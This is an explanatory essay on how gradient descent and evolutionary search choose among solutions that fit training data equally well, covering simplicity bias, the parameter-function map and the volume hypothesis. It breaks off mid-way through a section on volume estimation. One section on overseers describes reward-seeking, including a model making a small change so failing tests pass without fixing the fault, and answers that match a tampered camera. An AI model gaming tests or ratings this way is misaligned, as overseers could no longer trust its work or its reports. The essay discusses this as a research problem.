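# How gradient descent and evolutionary search determine which solutions generalise, and whether either produces deference

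## Why do training cases not settle which solution is found?

Machine learning is a way of building computer systems whose behaviour comes from examples instead of a programmer's instructions. The system is a model, which is a formula that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in the formula, and the large language models behind today's chatbots have billions of them. A training case is an input together with the right output or, where no single output is right, a way to score the model's output. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on the training cases, and training is a search for parameters that make the loss small. A model generalises when it succeeds on inputs that were not in the training cases.

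The two most important kinds of search are gradient descent and evolutionary search. Gradient descent repeatedly changes all the parameters a little, in the direction that most reduces the loss. Evolutionary search makes random variants and keeps the better ones, or gives them more weight. Natural selection and animal breeding are evolutionary searches too, with genes in place of parameters. Either kind of search can end at any of several solutions that do equally well in training but behave differently afterwards. For example, they may differ in deference, which means following another's instructions and accepting their correction even when one's own aims differ. Offspring may or may not defer to their parents, bred animals to their breeders, and AI models to the people who train them.

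### One step of each search

Take a model with a single parameter, output = *w* × input, and a single training case in which the input is 2 and the right output is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the model outputs 2. With the squared error as the loss, the loss is 16. Gradient descent calculates the slope of the loss at the current *w*, here −16, and moves *w* against the slope by some small multiple of it. With a multiple of 0.05, *w* goes to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. Further steps bring *w* close to 3. A model with many parameters has a slope for each one, and a step changes them all together:

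$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $\nabla L$ for the slopes of the loss and $\eta$ for the small multiple. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version, estimates the slopes from a few training cases at a time.

Evolutionary search does not need slopes. It might try *w* = 0.7 and *w* = 1.3, get losses of 21.16 and 11.56, and keep 1.3. The original evolution strategy of 1965 similarly compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better one (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026, *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*). Genetic algorithms keep a larger population, combine parts of its members, mutate the results and select among them.

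A modern evolution strategy (ES) makes many copies of a parent model, adds random noise to all the parameters of each copy, and scores them. It then moves the parent by the average of the perturbations, each weighted by how far its score was above or below the mean, rather than selecting the best copy. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used this method to adapt language models with billions of parameters. It needed only 30 copies per step, while earlier work on much smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. Dailey and colleagues found that the parent can improve even when every copy scores worse than it does, because the differences among the copies still indicate a useful direction.

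### Eight rules for five cases

Training cases seldom determine a single rule, however good the search. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with an example about breakfast, slightly varied here. A learner has to predict whether a bowl of oats is tasty from whether it is hot, whether it is bright in colour and whether it smells. These three yes/no features allow eight possible bowls, of which the learner has tried five. Three were cold (one dull and odourless, one dull and smelly, one bright and odourless), and all three were bad. The other two were hot and dull, one smelly and one odourless, and both were good.

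Three bowls remain, and each could be tasty or not, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules agree with everything the learner has tasted.

| Rule: a bowl is tasty if it is... | Cold, bright, smelly | Hot, bright, odourless | Hot, bright, smelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | no | yes | yes |
| hot and dull | no | no | no |
| hot, unless both bright and smelly | no | yes | no |
| hot, unless bright and odourless | no | no | yes |
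| hot, or both bright and smelly | yes | yes | yes |
| hot, or both bright and smelly, but not all three | yes | yes | no |
| dull and hot, or bright and smelly | yes | no | yes |
| dull and hot, or bright, smelly and cold | yes | no | no |

On every remaining bowl, four rules give one answer and four give the other. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that, in general, with *n* possible inputs, *k* possible outputs and *m* inputs observed, exactly $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the observations. At any unobserved input, equal numbers of these functions give each of the *k* outputs.

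In the 1990s, the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved that no preference among fitting rules beats another when averaged over all possible targets. This no-free-lunch result follows from the same kind of counting. Whatever a learner predicts for the three remaining bowls, one of the eight possible truths makes it right on all three, three make it wrong once, three make it wrong twice, and one makes it wrong every time, so on average it is right half the time. Every other learner gets the same average, including one that always picks the strangest rule in the table.

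The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all targets equally, which amounts to assuming that past cases carry no information about new ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that nobody has given a good reason to assume this. They defend a weaker claim, that any fixed procedure for drawing conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another procedure does well. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, add an empirical reply. Real datasets have regularities that make them compressible, whereas randomly chosen labels almost never do, so a learner biased towards those regularities can succeed on many different problems.

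Neither reply removes the need for a preference among solutions that fit the training cases equally well. Whatever leads a learning process to one of these solutions rather than another is usually called its inductive bias.

Most people would pick "hot" from the table because it is simple, but it is hard to say why simplicity is the right thing to prefer. Ebtekar and colleagues consider functions on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. The function $f(x) = x$ gives 0. The function $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ also fits all three observations, but gives 9. The standard advice in learning theory is to choose from a small family of functions, since a large one will contain something that fits by luck. But each of these two functions belongs to a family of 361 members, so this advice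 does not favour either.

Experience cannot supply the first preference either, since learning from past problems how to approach the next one is itself a learning problem, with the same number of fitting answers. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Each creature has one of these functions fixed in its genes and survives the day only if it gives the right output for that day's input. After three days, the survivors are those with the right outputs for 4, 8 and 11. If the starting population contained all functions in equal numbers, the survival rate on the fourth day is 1 in 19, the same as chance, because selection on the first three inputs did not favour any particular output for the fourth. The survivors do better than chance only if the starting population already leaned towards the right kind of function.

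The problem also occurs in real networks. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (Wu, Zhu and E, 2017) compared networks that read handwritten digits. All had perfect training accuracy, but some scored above 95% on new digits while others did about as well as random guessing. To get the bad networks, the researchers had to add deliberately misleading cases to the training set. Ordinary training rarely produced them, so something steers it away from bad solutions that also fit the training cases.

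Even when the training procedure is fixed, the solution it finds can vary widely. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that a single procedure can produce many models that score equally well on held-out test data but behave very differently in use. Its examples include medical imaging and language processing.

### Where a preference can come from

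A small model of the oats problem can include three separate sources of preference. The model has one weight each for hot, bright and smelly. It adds up the weights of the features a bowl has and outputs "tasty" if the total is more than one half. Each weight is a whole number from −2 to 2, so there are 125 possible settings.

One source is which rules the model can express. This model cannot produce the last five rules in the table under any setting, because all five would need brightness or smell to count in a bowl's favour, and the bad cold bowls rule that out.

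Another is the way parameters map to functions. Nine of the 125 settings fit the five tastings. Four of the nine give the rule "hot", four give "hot and dull", and only one gives "hot, unless both bright and smelly". Someone who drew settings at random until one fit would therefore get "hot" four times as often as "hot, unless both bright and smelly". Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, call the mapping from parameter settings to behaviours the parameter-function map. A behaviour's volume is the share of settings that produce it.

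The solution also depends on how the search moves and where it starts. A search might start with all three weights at zero, change one weight by one unit at a time, and accept only changes that reduce the number of errors. The only change that helps is to raise the weight on hot, after which the model fits all five cases with the rule "hot". If the weight on bright starts at −2 instead, the same procedure makes the same single step and stops at "hot and dull". The two searches use the same cases, model and way of moving, so they treat a hot, bright bowl differently only because they started from different weights.

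Older work tends to distinguish only two of these. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, separate representational bias, which fixes the hypotheses available to a learner, from procedural bias, which fixes the order in which the learner visits them and which ones it can reach at each step. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) makes a similar division, in which the architecture (the layout of the network) determines a class of functions and the optimiser (the search procedure) selects one of them. This division makes it easy to attribute every preference among the functions the architecture allows to the optimiser, including preferences that come from the parameter-function map.

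Mingard and colleagues give a way of telling the two apart. Write $P(f)$ for the probability that randomly drawn parameters produce the function $f$, and $P(S)$ for the probability that they produce any function that fits the training set $S$. For a fitting function, the probability of getting it by blind drawing, given that the draw fits, is

$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

They compare this with $P_{OPT}(f \mid S)$, the probability that an optimiser ends at $f$ when it starts from random parameters and trains until it makes no errors on $S$. If the two probabilities match, the search itself does not change how likely each solution is. In the oats model it clearly does, because blind drawing gives "hot" with probability 4/9, while the one-unit search gives it every time when started at zero.

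For large networks, it is less clear what determines the solution, and researchers disagree about where to look. The range of functions these networks can express explains little, because they can fit even randomly assigned labels. The remaining candidates are the map from parameters to functions and the search itself. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) excludes the search by studying an imaginary learner that picks at random among all the parameter settings that fit. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) treats the optimiser itself as a rich source of inductive bias that engineers could use deliberately.

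### Two rules that please an overseer

An overseer is the person or system that instructs, corrects and evaluates a model. Suppose each training case is a request from the overseer, followed by the overseer's rating of what the model did. The model could do well by following either the rule "do what the overseer asks" or the rule "do what the overseer will rate highly". If the overseer rates work highly exactly when it carries out the request, both rules lead to the same action in every case, so they earn the same score.

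The rules "Do what the overseer asks" and "Do what the overseer will rate highly" can fit the same training cases but lead to different actions in a new one. For example, an overseer asks a model to repair a faulty program and will judge the result by whether automatic tests pass. No proper repair is possible, but a small change would make the tests pass without fixing the fault. A model following the first rule would report that the repair failed, while one following the second would make the small change. Only the first model defers to its overseer, although both appear to.

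Researchers have described several versions of this problem. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a game-playing agent trained with a coin in a fixed place. When the coin is moved, the agent may fail to recognise it and travel competently to the wrong spot. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and answers questions about whether the diamond is safe. The system could report what its own calculations imply or what a person watching the camera would believe. The answers are the same until somebody tampers with the camera in a way that no viewer could notice. They write of these two ways of answering, "It's not obvious which one gradient descent would find."

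Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) directly study the version with ratings in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model a reward-seeker to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader (whatever scores its outputs) rewards. They argue that the difference matters because reward-seeking is likely to fail where good behaviour is most needed. A reward-seeker has no reason to do what its developers want when no grader is present, and it pursues what looks correct over what is correct when the grader is flawed. Safety tests also become less informative, because a model that aims for high scores may do well on them however it would behave elsewhere.

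The usual way to resolve an ambiguous training set is to add cases where the rival rules give different answers. In the oats example, tasting one hot, bright bowl would eliminate half the table. With an overseer this is much harder, because the ratings are the labels. When "do what the overseer asks" and "do what the overseer will rate highly" call for different actions, the second rule's action gets the higher rating by definition, so adding the case would train the model towards the wrong rule. A more careful overseer can correct the rating, but a model that correctly predicts the corrected rating scores well again, and, as Højmark and colleagues point out, training cannot penalise the underlying strategy. Christiano and colleagues also note that if the people who label the data ever make a mistake, the training cases are no longer neutral and favour the model that copies what people would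 believe.

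## Why do random parameter settings already favour simple solutions?

The preference that comes from the parameter-function map appears without any training. In the oats model, random settings gave "hot" four times as often as a more complicated rule. The imbalances in neural networks are larger by many orders of magnitude, and in most standard networks the frequently produced functions are simple.

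### Counting the free bits

Suppose that a model's parameters are a string of ten bits, which allows 1,024 settings, and that a certain behaviour appears whenever *k* particular bits have the right values. The other 10 − *k* bits can take any value, so $2^{10-k}$ settings produce the behaviour. That makes 128 settings when *k* is 3 and 4 when *k* is 8. Setting all ten bits by coin toss is therefore 32 times as likely to produce the behaviour that needs three bits as the one that needs eight.

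The simpler behaviour comes up more often because it leaves more bits free, not because the coin is biased towards it. Each free bit doubles the number of settings that produce the behaviour. But the example assumes that simple behaviours fix fewer bits, which may not be true of a real model. If every setting gave a different behaviour, a simple behaviour would be no more likely than a complex one. A general claim therefore requires a definition of simplicity and a reason to expect real models to map settings to behaviours as the ten-bit string does.

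### Random programs

Simplicity is usually defined using Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$ and then stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because the program has to contain the whole sequence.

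The definition depends on a choice of programming language or, more exactly, of universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. By the invariance theorem, switching machines changes $K(x)$ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on $x$. This constant is roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of this field, studied what a universal machine outputs when its program is random. Programs are written so that none is the beginning of another, and the machine can tell where each one ends. A given program of length $l$ then comes up with probability $2^{-l}$, just as fixing $l$ bits of the ten-bit string does. Adding up all the programs $p$ that output $x$ gives Solomonoff's prior:

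$$P(x) = \sum_{p \text{ outputs } x} 2^{-|p|}$$

The shortest program contributes $2^{-K(x)}$ on its own, so $P(x)$ is at least that large. Leonid Levin later proved that all the longer programs together can raise it only by a constant factor. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, give the combined result, known as the coding theorem:

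$$2^{-K(x)} \le P(x) \le 2^{-K(x)+O(1)}$$

Here $O(1)$ is a term that stays below some fixed limit for every $x$. Each extra bit of complexity therefore roughly halves the probability.

Solomonoff wanted a prior for predicting any sequence that a computer could generate. A predictor that does this exists in theory, but no computer can run it, so a real learner can only approximate it. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument for this. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence in which every bit is one that the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The predictor therefore never learns that sequence.

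### A bound for ordinary maps

A neural network is not a universal machine, so the coding theorem does not apply to it directly. Dingle and colleagues derived a weaker result for any computable map from inputs to outputs. For a network, the inputs are parameter settings and the outputs are the functions they produce.

The derivation starts with a short program that goes through all the inputs and records how often each output occurs. A standard coding method then gives frequent outputs short codes, so that an output $x$ with probability $P(x)$ has a code of about $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits. The program and the code together describe $x$, so an output produced by a large share of the inputs must have a short description for someone who already knows the map. If the map is simple, describing it too adds only a few bits, so the full description is still short.

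Since no general method can calculate $K(x)$, they replaced it with an estimate $\tilde K(x)$ from data compression. The result is

$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-(a\tilde K(x) + b)}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on $x$. By default $b$ is about 0, and $a$ is usually within a factor of ten of 1. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, an output with a complexity of 20 bits comes up at most about once in a million draws, and one of 30 bits at most about once in a billion.

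The argument needs five conditions:

- The map is simple, in that describing it takes far fewer bits than describing a typical output.
- There are many more inputs than outputs, so outputs can have very unequal shares.
- The number of outputs is large.
- The map is nonlinear, since a linear map cannot favour any output.
- The map does not produce many outputs like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but compression software cannot shorten.

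To show what happens when the first condition fails, Dingle and colleagues multiplied strings of 32 bits by a matrix of random +1s and −1s and turned each number in the result into a 0 or a 1. More than half of the inputs produced fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. The details of the random matrix determined which outputs were common. When they instead built the matrix by repeating one simple row, shifted by one place each time, the preference for simple outputs appeared.

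The bound sets only an upper limit on each output's probability. It implies that frequent outputs are simple, but a simple output can still be rare, and a map that made every output equally likely would also satisfy the bound. When a map is biased, random draws mostly give outputs whose probabilities are close to the limit, even though many other outputs are far below it. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* partly explains this. Outputs far below the limit come from unusually simple inputs, and since most inputs are complex, these outputs cannot have much probability in total.

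The bound has held for many systems, from RNA folding to a model of financial trading, but the predicted slope is less reliable. Hamzi and Dingle (2024), in *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map*, applied the bound to a simple equation for population growth with added noise. Simple outputs were more common, but the upper limit on probability fell with complexity at a slope of only 0.27 to 0.37, where theory predicts about 1. They suggest that too few samples or the noise may be responsible. For some settings of the equation, there is no preference for simplicity.

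### Evidence from untrained networks

A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) were the first to apply the bound to such networks. They acknowledge that the bound does not prove that a map is biased, so they tested a small network by sampling.

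The network had seven yes/no inputs, two layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes/no output. Seven inputs allow 128 combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) possible functions. The researchers sampled up to ten billion random parameter settings. If all functions had been equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never have appeared twice. Instead, the probabilities closely followed a rule under which the most common function has a probability of about 1%, the second most common is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on.

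To measure complexity, they wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs and counted the distinct patterns that a Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm found in it. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Drawing the parameters from different distributions made little difference. They estimate that the functions' probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, though this extrapolates the rule far beyond the range that ten billion draws can measure. In a larger network that classified 1,000 photographs, more probable sets of labels were again simpler. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) also cites a proof of simplicity bias for random wide ReLU networks with yes/no inputs.

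These results left open whether the bias helps networks to generalise, because the researchers could not vary it much. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied it by changing the size of the random initial weights. Their network had the same seven inputs but ten layers of 40 units and a different activation function, the S-shaped tanh. As the initial weights of such a network get larger, it enters a "chaotic" regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. They sampled 100 million random settings at each weight scale and found that the bias towards simple functions weakened as the weights grew.

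They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. With a weight scale of 1, the networks generalised well when the target function was simple. With a scale of 8, well into the chaotic regime, they did much worse on the same targets and typically found functions more complex than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that chose uniformly among all the functions that fit the training data never did better than chance.

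The chaotic network's simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as its average function. This very strong bias was not enough to make simple functions more likely overall, because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If the probability of each function falls as $2^{-K}$, every level of complexity is about equally likely in total, which is approximately what happened at a weight scale of 1. If the probability falls even slightly more slowly, complex functions dominate. With $2^{-0.8K}$, for instance, a function that is 50 bits more complex is about a trillion times less likely, but there are about $2^{50}$ times as many of them, so together they are about a thousand times more likely.

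A new version of the ten-bit string shows why an even balance between simple and complex behaviours is useful. If the first bit is 0, the next two bits select one of four simple behaviours, each with 128 settings. If the first bit is 1, the next seven bits select one of 128 complex behaviours, each with 4 settings. A random draw is therefore equally likely to give a simple or a complex behaviour. Suppose one of the simple behaviours is correct, and every wrong behaviour has a one in eight chance of fitting the training cases by luck. On average, the settings that fit will include all 128 for the correct behaviour and 112 for wrong ones. If a complex behaviour is correct instead, the settings that fit will include only 4 for the correct behaviour and about 128 for wrong ones, so the learner needs many more cases.

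Mingard and colleagues saw a similar pattern with handwritten digits and small photographs, where larger initial weights led to more complex functions and worse generalisation. They could not make the bias towards simple functions much stronger than in ordinary networks, so their experiments mostly show the effect of weakening it. They also note that gradient descent may add other useful biases.

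### The architecture sets the preferred complexity

Not all neural networks have this preference for simplicity. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave random weights to networks with two inputs and drew each network's function as a greyscale picture. They measured complexity by how rapidly the picture varied, by the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and by how well it compressed. Almost all the random ReLU networks produced simple pictures, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, the pictures became much more complex as depth and weights increased.

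Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also lowered complexity, as did layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Multiplying internal signals by one another raised complexity, and the number of units per layer had no effect. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for slowly varying functions. With random weights, it produced pictures that looked like white noise, and although gradient descent could train it, it was practically useless. They suggest that ReLU and residual connections became popular partly because engineers kept what worked on real data, where simple patterns are common.

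Transformers, the architecture behind today's chatbots, show a similar bias. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, each with new random weights. The sequences were more compressible than random text, and changing the activation function changed their complexity much as it did in the small networks. This is weaker evidence about the complexity of the underlying functions, since any model that strongly favours a few tokens (words or pieces of words) will produce repetitive, compressible text. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, 2026) found that untrained transformers give some tokens probabilities orders of magnitude higher than others, and traced this to a direction in the model's internal representations that varies with the random seed.

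### Simple in what sense?

Kolmogorov complexity is less objective for small problems than the invariance theorem suggests. The theorem's constant is negligible for very long strings, but the eight rules for the oats are short enough that changing the language can reverse their order of complexity. A language with a single word for "hot, unless both bright and smelly" would make that rule as simple as "hot".

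Practical measures of complexity also depend on the representation. Dingle, Batlle and Owhadi (2022) point out in *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* that most compression algorithms will treat an encrypted regular pattern as incompressible. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that several measures broadly agreed on which functions were simple, but left open which one best captures the regularities of the real world.

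A short program can also describe a function that networks rarely produce. Teney and colleagues trained networks to classify lists of whole numbers by the remainder of their sum after division by 10, 7 or 4. Each version takes about one line of code. ReLU networks solved only the version with 10. They could fit the training cases for the other two perfectly, but they failed on new cases because the correct answer changes too rapidly as the numbers change. Some networks with other activations solved all three after the researchers tuned them towards higher complexity. The simplicity that ReLU networks favour is therefore closer to smoothness than to short program length. A preference for simplicity can also be too strong for the task. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), researchers have constructed noisy datasets from which transformers fail to learn for this reason.

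Even if researchers agreed on a measure of simplicity, simple rules would not necessarily generalise. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that recent explanations of deep learning rely on the good reputation of the word "simplicity". Theorems support the standard advice to choose from a small family of rules, but they do not address how simple an individual rule is.

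Valle Pérez and colleagues do use a theorem about individual priors, which applies to a learner that draws random settings until one fits. Let $P(S)$ be the probability that a single draw fits all $m$ training cases. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's expected error $\epsilon$ on new cases satisfies

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 cases with yes/no labels and $\delta$ is 0.05. If $P(S)$ is $2^{-100}$, the error is at most about 8%. If all labellings are equally likely, $P(S)$ is $2^{-1000}$, and the guarantee is no better than guessing. The theorem does not depend on simplicity, and a prior that favoured bizarre functions would do as well on bizarre data. The guarantee depends on how well the prior matches the data, so simplicity bias explains good generalisation only if the functions people want networks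 to learn are simple in the same sense. Valle Pérez and colleagues and Mingard and colleagues both state this assumption openly, and the success of ordinary networks on many kinds of real data supports it.

A preference for simple solutions can still fail in particular cases, because the simplest rule that fits the data is not always the intended one. Teney and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits next to a coloured band. The correct output rose with both the digit and the intensity of the colour, so a network could rely on either. Networks with a preference for low complexity relied on the colour, the simpler feature. Accuracy on the digits peaked at an intermediate level of preferred complexity. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that people should distrust simple solutions to problems that engineers have failed to solve for decades,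 because such solutions probably depend on superficial features of the training set. Its proposed remedy starts by training a deliberately small network. If that network succeeds on a hard problem, this suggests that the data contain a shortcut.

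## Would random sampling find the same solutions as gradient descent?

Simple functions take up a large share of parameter space before any training, so gradient descent may add little of its own. According to the volume hypothesis, among the parameter settings that fit the training cases, those that generalise well fill far more volume than those that do not. If so, much as a dart thrown blindly at a world map usually hits ocean, a search would usually end at a good solution almost regardless of how it moved.

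Wu and colleagues proposed an early version of this idea in 2017. They concluded that good solutions must have vastly larger basins of attraction than bad ones, where a solution's basin is the set of starting points from which gradient descent ends at that solution. Four ways of drawing the starting weights all led to networks that classified about 99% of new handwritten digits correctly. Replacing SGD with gradient descent on 10,000 images at once lowered accuracy by at most about 1.5 percentage points. But they trained all these networks by some form of gradient descent, and the size of a basin depends on how the search moves, so a stricter test has to leave out the search.

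### Guess and check

Guess and check is the blind drawing from the oats example. It redraws all the parameters at random until they fit every training case, so each kind of solution turns up in proportion to its volume. If the networks found this way do as well on new cases as networks trained by gradient descent, volume is enough to explain gradient descent's performance. If they do worse, gradient descent must contribute something too.

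Random sampling becomes impractical as the training set grows. Labels assigned by coin toss would match 16 yes/no cases about once in 65,000 tries and 32 cases about once in four billion. Simplicity bias can improve these odds when the data are regular, but the number of tries needed still grows exponentially with the number of cases. Researchers therefore have to use tiny training sets or estimate the result of random sampling another way.

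### SGD as a Bayesian sampler

Guess and check samples functions from a Bayesian posterior, which Mingard and colleagues call $P_B(f \mid S)$. In 2021 they compared this posterior with the probability that SGD finds each function. Their main experiment used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, trained to tell even digits from odd ones on 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They counted two trained networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, which allows $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, functions. They trained a million networks from random starts, stopped each one when it made no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared.

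Random sampling would practically never find a network that fits 10,000 images, so they approximated it. As the layers of a random network become infinitely wide, its outputs follow a Gaussian process, which is a distribution over functions. This distribution can be conditioned on data with an exact formula if the labels are treated as the numbers −1 and 1, which the outputs should match as closely as possible. They drew a million functions this way. For cross-entropy, the more usual loss for classification, they needed a further approximation called expectation propagation, and the agreement with gradient descent was looser.

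With the squared error, the same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and random sampling, and their probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples covered 97.7% of the SGD runs. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process, so random sampling did slightly better. Most of the $10^{30}$ functions would get about half the test images wrong. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for other variants of SGD and for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data. They concluded that the parameter-function map is the main source of inductive bias and that the optimiser has a second-order effect.

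The approximations weaken this conclusion. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) object that an argument requiring infinite width does not apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues cite Wenzel and colleagues (2020), who found larger differences when they used Monte Carlo sampling to approximate networks of finite width. The squared error also sets a stricter test than guess and check. A network that outputs 0.01 for an odd digit and −0.01 for an even one labels both correctly, so it would pass guess and check, but its outputs are far from the targets of 1 and −1. Both methods also got fewer than two of the 100 test images wrong on average, which left little room for one to beat the other.

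### Guessing with sixteen images

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used guess and check on small training sets, drawing random parameters until they found some that fit the data. They also tried a pattern search, which looks for better parameters without calculating gradients. Both methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. The researchers inferred that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser.

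Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with LeNet, a small image network, and 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. They collected 2,000 networks that fit these images from each method. When they drew every starting weight uniformly from between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, the SGD networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and the guessed networks averaged 82.8%. When they used Kaiming initialisation, the standard method, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, the SGD average rose to 96.3% but the guessed networks did not improve.

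Both results follow from the way ReLU networks respond to scale. Doubling all the weights in one layer of these networks doubles every output, so the largest output is still the largest and the labels do not change. The scale of the weights therefore doesn't affect guess and check, but it does affect SGD, because the cross-entropy loss depends on how far the right output is ahead of the wrong one. The slope of the loss is about 0.27 when the right output is ahead by 1, and about 0.00005 when it is ahead by 10. Large starting weights produce large outputs, so SGD almost stops changing the weights once it has labelled the training images correctly, even if some of them are very close to the boundary between the two classes. Chiang and colleagues had in effect compared guess and check with SGD that had stopped too early.

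Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already made no training errors, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the volume hypothesis. If nearly all settings that fit the training data generalised as well as the ones SGD reaches, SGD would have had little to improve.

Chiang and colleagues also reported that guessing works better in wider networks. They compared networks whose losses were similar after dividing out the size of the weights. Peleg and Hein argue that this correction is unreliable across networks of different widths. When they instead divided by how sharply the output can change with the input, the trend reversed. They therefore based their conclusions on plain test accuracy, which needs no correction.

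Peleg and Hein compared SGD with guessing on three architectures, using pairs of classes from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Wider networks improved the results of SGD, but left the results of guessing and the chance that a random guess would fit the data about the same. So the benefit of width came from SGD, which found solutions that separated the classes by a larger margin. Extra layers made guessing consistently worse and made SGD either worse or no better, which suggests that the harm came from the architecture. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general. They never used more than 32 training images for guessing, and they suspect that deeper networks would help guessing too if there were enough data.

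### Measuring volume with a random walk

Physicists have methods for a similar problem, counting how many arrangements of a system's particles have a given energy. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied one of these methods to a small network that learned to classify points arranged in spirals. Among settings with no training errors, the test accuracy shared by the largest volume of settings was very high, and it increased with the network's depth. Physicists call the logarithm of such a volume entropy.

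In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this to four tasks, including predicting house prices and recognising digits from 250 MNIST images. For low training losses, they estimated how much of parameter space gives each level of test performance. The levels that filled the most space were generally as good as or better than those SGD reached. The version published in 2026 adds that this advantage over SGD was larger in narrower networks. In one task it disappeared in wide enough networks, which is consistent with Peleg and Hein's finding that width mainly helps SGD.

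Two methods that reach the same test accuracy may have found different kinds of solution. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks that had learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock. Some were sampled from high-volume regions, and others were trained with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent. After both groups memorised new data containing errors, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75%.

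Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tried to reconcile Yang and colleagues' results with those of Peleg and Hein. They noticed that the two groups had used very different amounts of data, so they tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images covering all ten digits. To make counting possible, they allowed each weight to be only +1 or −1. Their base network has 75,958 weights and so $2^{75{,}958}$ possible settings. Each setting has a training accuracy $A$ and a test accuracy $Q$, and they aimed to estimate $g(A,Q)$, the number of settings with each pair of accuracies.

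They used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which estimates these numbers during a random walk through the settings:

1. Begin at some setting of the weights, with the same estimate of $g$ for every pair of accuracies.
2. Propose flipping a few weights, typically three to nine, and calculate the new accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$.
3. Accept the change with probability $\min\left(1, \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right)$, using the current estimates. Otherwise stay put.
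4. Multiply the estimate for the pair where the walk now stands by a factor $f$, initially about 2.718, and record the visit.
5. When the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, replace $f$ with its square root, clear the record of visits and continue. Stop when $f$ is almost exactly 1.

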